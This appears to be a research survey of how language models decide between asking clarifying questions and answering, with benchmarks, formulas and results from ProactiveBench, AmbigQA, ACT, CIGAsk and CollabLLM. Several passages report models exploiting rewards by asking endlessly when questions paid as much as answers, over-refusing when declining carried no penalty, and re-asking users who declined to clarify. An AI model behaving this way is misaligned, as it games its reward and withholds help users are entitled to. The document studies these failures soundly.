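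Telling the models that moving the object might help raised average accuracy across the tasks by 8.3 points, to 25.8%, but it had a similar drawback. In 16% of cases, the models kept asking for changes until they ran out of steps, even after the object had become visible. They did even worse without a list to choose from, and the best open model made a valid suggestion in only about 11% of its replies.

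De Min and colleagues then trained two of the models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned a reward. A correct name earned 1, a valid suggestion earned r, which they set to 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and anything else earned 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and a valid suggestion earns r, so the model should ask when p is below r. This is the ask-or-act rule with G = 1, B = 0 and c = 1 − r.

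With r set to 0.5, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 11.0% to 37.4%, compared with 34.0% for the best untrained model. It made 0.9 suggestions per attempt. With r set to 1, a suggestion was always worth at least as much as a correct answer. The model then made about 15 suggestions per attempt and rarely named the object.

Both models were trained only on sketches and cropped photographs, but they also improved on the other types of task. The improvement on hidden objects was small. Qwen rose from 0% to 13.6% with r at 0.75, and LLaVA-NeXT Mistral rose from 0% to 19.3% with r at 1, although both could name all of these objects once the blocks no longer hid them.

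## Deciding whether to ask or answer in text questions

An assistant answering a factual question in a chat window has only the user's words, what it learned in training and any documents it can look up, with no scene to look at. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, and the user hasn't said which film they mean.

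Ambiguous questions are common. Most of the studies below use AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches for which annotators looked up the possible answers and wrote a more specific question for each. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,832 of these questions, of which 58.5% were ambiguous, with three readings on average. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) lists causes of ambiguity such as names with two meanings ("the source of Nile" is also a board game), pronouns that refer to nobody in particular ("When did he land on the moon?") and missing dates ("How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?"). The models of the time were poor at spotting these problems, and prompting them to reason step by step hardly helped.

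*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) splits the assistant's job into three decisions: whether to ask, what to ask, and how to use the reply. Each depends on the others, since a question is useless if its wording confuses the user or the assistant can't use the answer. To study the first and third decisions separately, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3.5 all the interpretations of each input and had it write a clarifying question and a reply matching each interpretation.

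With these questions and replies, GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 22.7% to 40.8% when every reading counted equally, and from 51.8% to 61.8% when common readings counted for more. The second gain was smaller because a model that guesses the common reading is often right without asking. For example, few people who say "She's from Boston" mean Boston, Georgia. GPT-3 still got many questions wrong after a good clarification, so ambiguity caused only some of its errors.

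### Simulating the user's reply

Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, decides whether to ask by first having the model simulate the conversation. The model writes a clarifying question, then writes ten replies as the user, with some randomness so that they can differ. A second model groups replies with the same meaning, putting two together if one of them, read with the question, implies the other. The method then computes the entropy of the groups by multiplying each group's share of the replies by −log₂ of that share and adding the results. Gervits's robot used the same measure to choose its questions.

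| Groups among ten replies | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 and 2 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 | 1.49 bits |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 | 0.47 bits |
| All 10 together | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |

The first question is the best candidate for clarification, because the simulated users want different things. In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asks whether they mean awards won or nominations. The simulated user means awards won in 80% of the replies, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

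KnowNo, the robot planner, used solved examples to set its cut-off for asking. Entropy only ranks the questions, so Zhang and Choi fixed a budget, such as asking about 10% of them, and measured how much of the total possible gain each method obtained. With a 10% budget, choosing at random would obtain 10% of the gain on average. On question answering with GPT-3, Intent-Sim obtained 17% of the gain with a 10% budget and 49% with a 30% budget. With a small Llama 2 model, it obtained 6% and 26%, which is worse than random. With ten replies per question, no entropy score between 0 and 0.47 is possible, so many questions tie.

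### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

A simpler method has the model answer the original question several times and measures how much the answers differ. For GPT-3 this did as well as Intent-Sim, but it doesn't show why the answers differ. Suppose a model answers the Jungle Book question ten times, giving Holloway five times and Johansson five times. The entropy is 1 bit, and asking "Which film?" would resolve the ambiguity. The entropy would also be 1 bit if the user had specified the 1967 film and the answers split evenly between Holloway and another actor because the model hadn't learned the cast well. In that case the user couldn't help, because they don't know the answer either. The model would need to look it up or tell the user that it can't answer reliably.

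Papers often call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Intent-Sim is meant to isolate aleatoric uncertainty by measuring differences in what the user might mean. How much clarification helps depends on the facts the model has learned. When Baan and colleagues gave models the specific version of each ambiguous question, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, while Qwen3 8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Qwen mostly lacked the facts, so a clarifying question would have taken the user's time with almost no gain in accuracy.

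In Baan and colleagues' method, the model reads ten of its own answers before choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain. Answers that each mention a different context, such as "in the US" and "in Canada", suggest that it should ask, while those that simply contradict one another suggest that it should abstain. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across six models when each used its best prompt and had a second round after any clarification. However, this figure excludes the questions on which the models abstained, and abstaining produced most of the gain for the Qwen models.

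The method was much worse at choosing when to ask. Of the questions each model chose to clarify, between 55% and 64% were ambiguous, barely different from the 58.5% in the whole collection. Gemini did better (77%) when a prompt described the three options without showing sampled answers. Baan and colleagues found that models sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain their own errors. If the sampled answers named different actors for one character, a model might conclude that the film had several adaptations and ask the user about versions that didn't exist.

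*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) compares the answers of several different models. This comparison can also fail, because models may disagree about a question that is answerable under reasonable assumptions, or agree even though essential information is missing. Asked for "some gift ideas", for example, they might all suggest the same generic presents. *CLAIM* therefore has another model judge whether the request is missing anything, and a further model settles any disagreement. To choose among possible clarifying questions, it simulates a reply to each and measures how much the entropy of the answers falls. A question that reduced the entropy from 1.49 bits to 0.47 would score 1.02 bits. Because this process takes many calls to several models, *CLAIM* uses it to prepare training examples for a single model instead of running it for every user.

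### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

A model may be able to recognise an ambiguous question and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this in ten models with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous, and 2,460 specific rewrites of the ambiguous ones. Six of the models were from OpenAI, two were Claude models and two were from Qwen, all well behind today's best.

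In one test, the model received an explanation of what an ambiguous question is and had to classify each question. In the other, the model simply received the question to answer, and a separate model checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The first three columns of figures below are for the tests without passages.

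| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks when given passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
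| Average of all ten | 61.9% | 49.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The models rarely asked for clarification, regardless of whether they judged a question ambiguous when prompted. Baan and colleagues similarly found that six other models, by default, asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, which would fit the effect of preference training described in the previous section.

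The evidence that the models can identify ambiguous questions is weaker. On average, they called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5 14B hardly distinguished between the two. The prompt listed several kinds of ambiguity to look for, which may have encouraged the models to call clear questions ambiguous. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Tang and colleagues found questions in AmbigQA that were marked as ambiguous but weren't, such as "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?", which has two parts but one meaning. If the models asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would ask many unnecessary questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, already asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

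The asking rates are also less exact than they look. For GPT-4.1, the checking model found an answer in 99.5% of responses to ambiguous questions, and almost no refusals or clarifying questions, yet it labelled only 91.7% as containing just an answer. Even if the roughly 8% with inconsistent labels all contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions. But the labels don't measure how many of the direct answers were bad. A response that gives the actors for both films counts as a direct answer, and so does one that picks a film without saying so.

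Retrieved passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% and cut the rate of asking for clarification by about two-thirds. With passages, GPT-4o recognized only 62.4% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80.3% without them, but it misclassified far fewer clear questions. Six of the ten models recognized fewer ambiguous questions with passages, and four recognized more. Su and Cardie think models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether several answers would fit. If a search returned only pages about the 2016 film, for example, the model would have good support for naming Johansson and nothing pointing to the other film. An agent that searches over many steps could repeat this mistake with each search.

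### When the user's reply doesn't help

These studies mostly assume that a user who is asked a sensible question will give a sensible answer. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested what models do when that fails. They started from 1,020 unclear requests in four groups:

- unclear wording, as in "Please tell me about the seal"
- an unclear goal, as in "Help me write a report"
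- missing context, as in "Tell me how to reach London"
- assumptions about knowledge or taste, as in "Recommend a good movie"

Each request comes with a clarifying question and replies from six simulated users, which gives 6,120 conversations. One user supplies the missing detail precisely. The other five respectively give a vague reply, change the subject, contradict themselves, state something false, and refuse to clarify. The user who refuses may also tell the assistant to proceed anyway. These unhelpful replies are a fifth kind of ambiguity, which arises during the conversation.

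The model has to choose between asking and answering at each turn, and it asks far more often than in ordinary question answering. GPT-4.1 chose to ask a clarifying question for 77.7% of the original requests, compared with 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. The requests differ, but much of the gap probably comes from requiring the model to choose.

Luo and colleagues score whether the model answers or asks again after the user replies. Answering is correct if the user was precise or refused to clarify, and asking again is correct for the other four kinds of reply. The table shows how often six of the ten models chose correctly. The last row gives the calculated rate for an assistant that always asks.

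| Correct choices, to the nearest 1% | Precise | Refuses | Vague | Off topic | Contradictory | False | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 41 | 82 | 89 | 82 | 70 | 72 |
| o3 | 56 | 57 | 73 | 77 | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 15 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 84 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 36 | 95 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 39 | 85 | 91 | 89 | 89 | 77 |
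| Qwen2.5 7B | 97 | 73 | 37 | 60 | 42 | 39 | 58 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

Most models seem to handle vague and contradictory users well, but an assistant that always asked would handle them perfectly, and its average would be only about ten points below the best model's. After the user had refused to clarify, Gemini asked again in about 85% of cases. In the ask-or-act rule, the chance r of a useful reply is then close to zero, so another question is hardly ever worth asking. It is better to answer on a stated assumption.

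Luo and colleagues conclude that models mainly ask too little, and that this gets worse as conversations go on. In the table above, however, eight of the ten models had a higher rate of unnecessary questions after a precise reply or a refusal than of premature answers after the other replies. The decline over time may also be partly an effect of scoring. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. For all ten models, second-turn accuracy is within a percentage point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average in the table. This would happen if a conversation counted as correct only when both choices were right, and the score would then fall even if the model chose equally well each time. Three models scored higher on the third turn than on the second.

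Intent-Sim did poorly in this test. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 61.6% of the time with it, compared with 71.2% without it. After a user refused to answer a question, the model with Intent-Sim chose correctly only 15% of the time. This is probably because the method simulates users who answer the question. The simulated answers can vary widely, which favours asking even when the real user has just declined to answer.

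Luo and colleagues built a system that tracks which details are missing or conflicting and guesses which of the six kinds of user it has. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average to 88.4%, and its score after refusals from 44.4% to 81.7%. But the system picks from the same six categories that the researchers used to write the replies, and the category determines the correct choice. Real users who fit none of the six, or who change during a conversation, would be a harder test.

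### Does ambiguity belong to the question or to the model?

All the scores so far depend on human-written lists of readings. Tang and colleagues object that a model may have learned only some of those readings. A question about The Jungle Book has two possible answers for a model that has learned about both films, but a model that has learned about only the 2016 film has one answer and nothing to clarify.

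Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* that whether a question is ambiguous depends on what the model knows. A question about "the national championship" may be ambiguous to a model that knows of championships in both tennis and golf, but not to one that knows of only one sport's. They had models rewrite questions more specifically and measured how much this reduced the models' uncertainty. Training Llama 2 7B on about 3,100 examples chosen with this measure worked better on five other sets of questions than training it on all 10,036 labelled examples. This result favours their view but isn't conclusive, because the clear questions in the smaller set were also ones that the model already answered correctly.

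Tang and colleagues define the world ambiguity of a question x as the size of W(x), the set of answers that are correct under some reading. They define model ambiguity as the size of M(x), the set of answers in W(x) that a particular model can give. The question is ambiguous for that model if M(x) has at least two members.

Their method for estimating M(x), CircleClar, tests whether the model can go from an answer to a clarified question and back again:

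1. The model lists all the plausible answers it can think of, six times over, and a program merges those that mean the same.
2. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should have only that answer.
3. The model answers each specific question ten times. The method keeps the original answer if it is the most frequent one and appears at least six times.

Suppose a model lists Holloway, Johansson and Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the 2016 film. If it writes a more specific question for each of the first two, one about the 1967 film and one about the 2016 film, answering those questions should produce the same names. No accurate version of the question about the snake has Murray as its answer, so the model will probably discard him. Two answers remain, so the model should ask which film the user means. If only one remained, it would give that answer, and if none did,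 it would abstain.

The researchers tested CircleClar on four models, using questions from AmbigQA, a corrected set of 100 questions, and database requests. It recovered the answer sets best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and data. On the corrected questions, it found exactly the right set 54% of the time with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 31% for an earlier method that combines a model's answers to several clarified questions. With GPT-5.5, the earlier method did better, 50% to 35%. CircleClar can only keep answers that the model lists in the first step, so it misses some that GPT-5.5 could give if asked about the specific film.

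CircleClar was also best at deciding when to answer, ask or abstain in most comparisons. Telling a model the same rule without having it build the set of answers gave little consistent improvement. Intent-Sim and most other older methods were close to chance at detecting model-dependent ambiguity. These results need caution because the researchers used a stricter version of CircleClar's own test to decide which answers a model knows. They also used their own rule to define the correct action, so the results show that the method follows the rule well, but not that the rule is right for users.

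Suppose a model knows the cast of the 2016 film but not that of the 1967 one. M(x) then contains only Johansson, so under the rule the model answers without asking, and a user who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer. If the model knew that both films existed, it could have asked which one the user meant and admitted that it didn't know the older cast. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer.

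The ask-or-act rule can account for such a case. Let p be the chance that the user means the film the model knows. As before, G is the value of a correct answer, B the value of a wrong one and c the cost of asking. Let A be the value of an honest "I don't know". Answering at once is worth pG + (1 − p)B, and asking first is worth pG + (1 − p)A − c. The assistant should therefore ask when:

(1 − p)(A − B) > c

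If both films are equally likely and c is 2, asking is worthwhile when a wrong answer is more than 4 points worse than an admission of ignorance. A wrong answer is probably not that bad in a film quiz, but it could easily be when the question is about the dose of a drug sold in two strengths. If the assistant can look up the second answer, G replaces A and the case for asking is stronger.

The user's risk of a wrong answer thus depends on the readings the question actually has, while the benefit of asking depends on what the assistant can do with the reply. Tang and colleagues' measure helps estimate that benefit. In their tests, the larger models had learned more of the valid answers, so asking would be worthwhile for more questions with a stronger model. But a low count doesn't show that the user's risk is low, since the model may not have learned about the other film.

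No method that relies on a model's own answers can reveal an interpretation the model doesn't know. The model can still state which interpretation it used, as in "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film", so that a user who meant the older film will notice. Baan and colleagues found that models often left out such details when told to answer briefly, although their accuracy barely fell.

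## Training language models to ask

The easiest way to get a model to ask more questions is to tell it to ask when it is unsure, but it often asks at the wrong time. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, prompted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose between asking and answering in conversations about financial tables. The model asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to ask, but the first obstacle is that ordinary preference training can teach models to answer without asking.

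### Why an answer beats a question

Raters in preference training usually compare candidate replies without seeing how the conversation would continue, so a clarifying question looks like an unfinished answer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of an ambiguous question, "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with soccer players and Gemini with an American football quarterback, and neither mentioned the other sport.

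Suppose five people type this question, and three of them mean soccer. The table compares three possible replies, using illustrative numbers.

| Reply | People with the right answer now | After one more turn |
|---|---|---|
| "Cristiano Ronaldo" | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Do you mean this season or last season?" | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the five vote after one turn, the three who meant soccer will choose the immediate answer, so it wins even if the other two prefer the question about the sport. Asking about the sport would have given all five a suitable answer one turn later. Asking about the season is no better than answering immediately, because the assistant would still have to guess the sport.

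An automatic judge can also prefer a wrong answer to a clarifying question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared two replies to a request for a program that splits a text file into words. One supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other first asked about the user's preferences. A language model that rated helpfulness gave the incorrect code a higher rating, but a score that accounted for the next two or three turns strongly favoured the question.

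Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, which predicts the raters' preferences. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for biases in such models, lists a preference for replies that answer plainly and upfront. This fits the earlier finding by Shaikh and colleagues that questions were more common among rejected replies than preferred ones. It supports that finding only indirectly, because a model can prefer plain answers over wordy ones without preferring answers over questions.

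### Judging a question by the answer that follows

Zhang and colleagues let the conversation continue before deciding which reply was better. They used AmbigQA and the larger collection of Google searches it was drawn from, in which annotators often gave different answers to the same search. Each accepted answer represented one user who had that answer in mind.

1. The system generates six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
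2. For each question, a second model plays each user in turn and replies as someone who expects that user's answer.
3. The assistant answers every user. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected.
4. The direct answer gets a score from the same users, and it wins any tie with a question.

With k users, expected answers yᵢ and actual answers ŷᵢ, the score is:

score = (1/k) Σᵢ [ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

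The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. In the football example, the question about the sport scores 1 and the other two replies score 0.6. The tie-break, which is the only penalty for asking, then ranks the direct answer above the question about the season. In the ask-or-act rule, this makes c barely above zero, so a question that helps one extra user always ranks above a direct answer.

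The researchers then trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred reply and l is the rejected one. π is the probability the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the model favours w over l more strongly than it did at the start.

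Three small models were trained, first to imitate 8,000 questions written by GPT-4, then with DPO on about 65,000 searches. GPT-4 played the users in the final test of 1,960 questions. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. F1 compares the set of answers the system gave its users with the set they expected.

| Training | How often it asks | F1, clear questions | F1, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
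| Direct answers only | Never | 25.4 | 16.8 |
| Imitating GPT-4's questions | Always | 31.0 | 21.6 |
| The same, then a reward model trained on single replies | Always | 31.0 | 25.7 |
| The same, then scores from the following turn | Always | 38.3 | 28.2 |
| Free to ask or answer, scores from the following turn | 56% | 28.9 | 21.1 |

Across all questions, looking one turn ahead beat the single-reply reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points with all three base models. Looking ahead clearly helps a model choose which question to ask.

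The gain on clear questions is suspicious, because they contain nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking can help a model find the right answer in general, but some of their examples suggest that the simulated user gave hints. Asked who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, the model repeated the question, "Which individual or organization won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014?" GPT-4, which played the user and had the expected answer in its prompt, replied, "The individuals who won." The plural reveals that there was more than one winner, which a real person asking the question might not know. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but that doesn't remove hints like this one.

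The evidence that the model learned when to ask is much weaker. In the last row, the Llama 2 model's choices of whether to ask matched the human labels on 53.7% of questions. Given its overall rate of asking, this implies that it asked for clarification on roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones. Its F1 across all questions was 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking at random equally often.

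Human labels may be the wrong standard here because they don't show whether the model can use the reply. A separate classifier trained on the labels matched them better (59.0%) but led to a slightly lower F1 (23.9). This supports training on results, though the difference is small.

### Contrasting asking with answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from conversations in which each assistant turn is labelled "clarify" or "answer". The recorded turn becomes the preferred reply, and Gemini Ultra writes the rejected reply, which takes the other action at the same point.

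For example, a user asks for a company's total liabilities, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. The preferred reply asks which year the user means, and the rejected reply gives a figure. Both replies respond to the same request, so they differ mainly in whether they ask for clarification.

During training, the model also produces its own reply at each point. If it answers where the label is "clarify", or asks where it should answer, its reply replaces the rejected one. If it correctly asks, a simulated user responds and the conversation continues until the model answers. If that final answer is good, the whole exchange becomes the new preferred example; otherwise it becomes the rejected one. The model then learns from the updated pair with the DPO loss.

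Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on only 50 to 250 conversations. They compared ACT with training the model to imitate the recorded replies and with ordinary DPO, which treated a larger Gemini model's replies as preferred and a smaller one's as rejected. Their datasets include PACIFIC, which has questions about financial tables, and Abg-CoQA, which has questions about short passages. They report accuracy and two kinds of F1 score for the choice to ask or answer, which together imply the approximate asking rates below.

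| Test and training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Final answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC, 50 conversations: imitation | 35% | 3% | 61.3 |
| PACIFIC, 50 conversations: ordinary DPO | 18% | 2% | 45.2 |
| PACIFIC, 50 conversations: ACT | 57% | 2% | 61.9 |
| PACIFIC, 250 conversations: imitation | 75% | 4% | 63.3 |
| PACIFIC, 250 conversations: ordinary DPO | 77% | 3% | 62.5 |
| PACIFIC, 250 conversations: ACT | 75% | 2% | 65.7 |
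| Abg-CoQA, 250 conversations: imitation | 47% | 43% | 59.8 |
| Abg-CoQA, 250 conversations: ordinary DPO | 0% | 0% | 70.9 |
| Abg-CoQA, 250 conversations: ACT | 10% | 4% | 75.1 |

On the financial questions, ACT was most useful when examples were scarce. With 250 conversations, the other methods had caught up on ambiguous queries, and ACT's remaining advantage was that it asked fewer needless questions. On Abg-CoQA, ACT still missed about nine in ten ambiguous queries. Only about 12% of the queries there are ambiguous, so accuracy alone would hide this problem. Ordinary DPO hardly ever asked, and it had the highest accuracy of the three methods (88%).

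Simulating the rest of the conversation mostly improved how the model used the user's reply. With 50 PACIFIC conversations, removing the simulation barely changed the model's choice between asking and answering, but it lowered the score for answers given after a clarifying question from 57.2 to 50.1.

### One reward for the question, another for the decision

ACT treats a good question and a mediocre one alike if both eventually lead to an acceptable answer. CIGAsk, a method from Li and colleagues, scores each question separately. They trained Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning, with five attempts at every query. They rewarded each attempt for the accuracy of its final answer and added two rewards for clarification.

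The first is called counterfactual information gain. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer y* twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

gain = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without it)

The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. Suppose a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers two years, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.10 before the reply. This probability and those below are illustrative.

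| Exchange | Probability after the reply | Gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which period?" brings the reply "2019" | 0.60 | log(0.60/0.10) = 1.79 | 0.54 |
| "Could you provide more context?" brings a repeat of the query | 0.11 | log(0.11/0.10) = 0.10 | 0.03 |
| "Which period?" brings the wrong year | 0.05 | −0.69, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The specific question receives about eighteen times as much reward as the vague one. The last row shows a weakness, since a good question receives less reward if the simulated user makes a mistake.

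The copy has to be frozen because otherwise the measure used to score the model's questions would change as the model learned. When Li and colleagues had the model in training both ask the questions and score them, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries.

The second reward depends on whether human annotators labelled the query ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
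| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward is asymmetric because asking about an ambiguous query earns a bonus, whereas not asking about a clear one earns nothing. If a query is ambiguous with probability a, the expected reward is 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) for asking and −0.3a for answering. A model that maximised this reward alone would ask whenever a exceeded one third.

Training must include some penalty for needless questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to decline unanswerable questions, reports that the model refused far too often when there was no penalty for declining answerable ones. Similarly, the models in ProactiveBench kept making suggestions when a suggestion earned as much reward as a correct answer.

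The main test used 1,952 PACIFIC queries, about 16% of them ambiguous. GPT-4o simulated the user, with the true meaning of each query in its prompt.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Prompted to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
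| Answer reward and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer reward and asymmetric reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

CIGAsk fails to ask about 12.7% of ambiguous queries and asks unnecessarily about 26.0% of clear ones. Since clear queries are far more common in PACIFIC, about six in ten of the conversations in which it asked a question did not need one. Adding the information reward increased the rate of unnecessary questions on clear queries from 16.7% to 26.0%, possibly because a simulated user's reply can make the right answer more likely even when the query was clear.

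The base model also affects how often the trained model asks. The same training on Gemma 2 9B produced a model that asked clarifying questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. On Zephyr, ACT's base model, the rates were 71.2% and 4.4%. ACT's implied rates of 75% and 2% were at least as good as those for Zephyr, and it used far fewer training conversations. However, CIGAsk's answers after a clarifying question scored higher than ACT's (0.686 against 0.620). The two groups tested their models differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

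Each figure also comes from only one training run. When Li and colleagues reduced the asymmetric reward from 0.3 to 0.1, F1 fell to 0.702, below the 0.736 they got with no asymmetric reward. Chance differences between runs could explain this odd result, and if so, some other gaps in the table may also be due to chance.

### Learning the benchmark instead of the user

All three methods learn from simulated users, and ACT and CIGAsk also need someone to label each query as ambiguous or clear. A model trained this way may learn to ask questions when a benchmark rewards them, which may not be when a person needs them.

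Chen and colleagues also used a third collection, AmbigSQL, whose ambiguous requests they made by having Gemini remove a detail from clear database requests. For example, "Which professionals live in the state of Indiana" became "Which ones live in the state of Indiana". After training on 250 conversations, with either imitation or ACT, models chose correctly between asking and answering more than 99% of the time, but got the right database result only about half the time. The models had probably learned to spot the signs of a deleted detail. That may not help with a real request for "our biggest customers", which is a complete phrase but could mean the biggest by revenue or by number of orders.

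The labels can be wrong, as some in AmbigQA are. Chen and colleagues say that treating the labels as objective is the biggest limitation of their work, and that noisy labels could teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

A different problem is that simulated users are usually willing and able to answer. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing GPT-4o as the simulator with weaker models. A 7-billion-parameter simulator worked nearly as well, but with a 3-billion-parameter one, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. In eight conversations the researchers checked by hand, the smaller simulator's reply matched the user's true meaning only once. When asked which expense it meant, for example, it named research and development, although the user it was playing wanted selling and administrative costs. People also misread questions and give wrong answers,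 so training on realistic users might produce a model that asks less.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares models trained with patient and impatient simulated users. Both kinds of training helped the models recover missing information, but training with impatient users gave no clear advantage when the test users were also impatient. Both models also stopped asking too early. When free to decide how many questions to ask patient users, the model trained with patient users got 1.9 fewer answers on average than when it had to ask a number matched to the missing details, and the model trained with impatient users got 4.8 fewer.

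*Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, includes a reward for questions that users can answer. None of the other three methods directly penalises a question for being hard to answer.

### Transfer to new tasks

Tests on unfamiliar tasks show whether what a model has learned applies beyond one benchmark. Li and colleagues tested their PACIFIC-trained model on two collections of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% of those in NQ Open, and its requests were sensible. They describe this as conservative and well targeted. But AmbigQA was built from NQ Open, and its annotators judged more than half of the search queries they examined to be ambiguous. By that standard, the model asked for clarification too rarely, which is the main reason it avoided unnecessary requests.

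Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on conversations about programming, then tested it on Abg-CoQA's passages without further training. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. The increase in percentage points was about twice as large for ambiguous questions, so some of the ability to tell them apart carried over from programming. GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15.4% of the ambiguous questions and 4.4% of the clear ones.

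Better questions may not improve the result. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions and tested on customer-service tasks that require tools. On 21 of 25 retail tasks, more of its questions led to records the task needed, and no fewer did on the other four. But the comparison was inconclusive for airline tasks, and about half of the model's questions nearly repeated earlier ones.

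### What happened with people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 paid participants. Each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, its base model, or the base model with a prompt that encouraged questions.

CollabLLM's training score covers more than clarification. For each reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to two turns, three times over. The reply's reward is the average of:

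task score − min(λ × length, 1) + a judge's rating of the interaction

Here λ sets the penalty for text that the user has to read or write. The model can therefore earn rewards by making suggestions or writing less, as well as by asking.

Participants rated their documents and the interaction from 1 to 10, and the researchers recorded how long each participant took. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. About 57% of its users rated their documents "very good", compared with 39% for the untrained model. CollabLLM users were 15.6% faster than users of the prompted model, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over". But a CollabLLM user also complained of having to repeat information.

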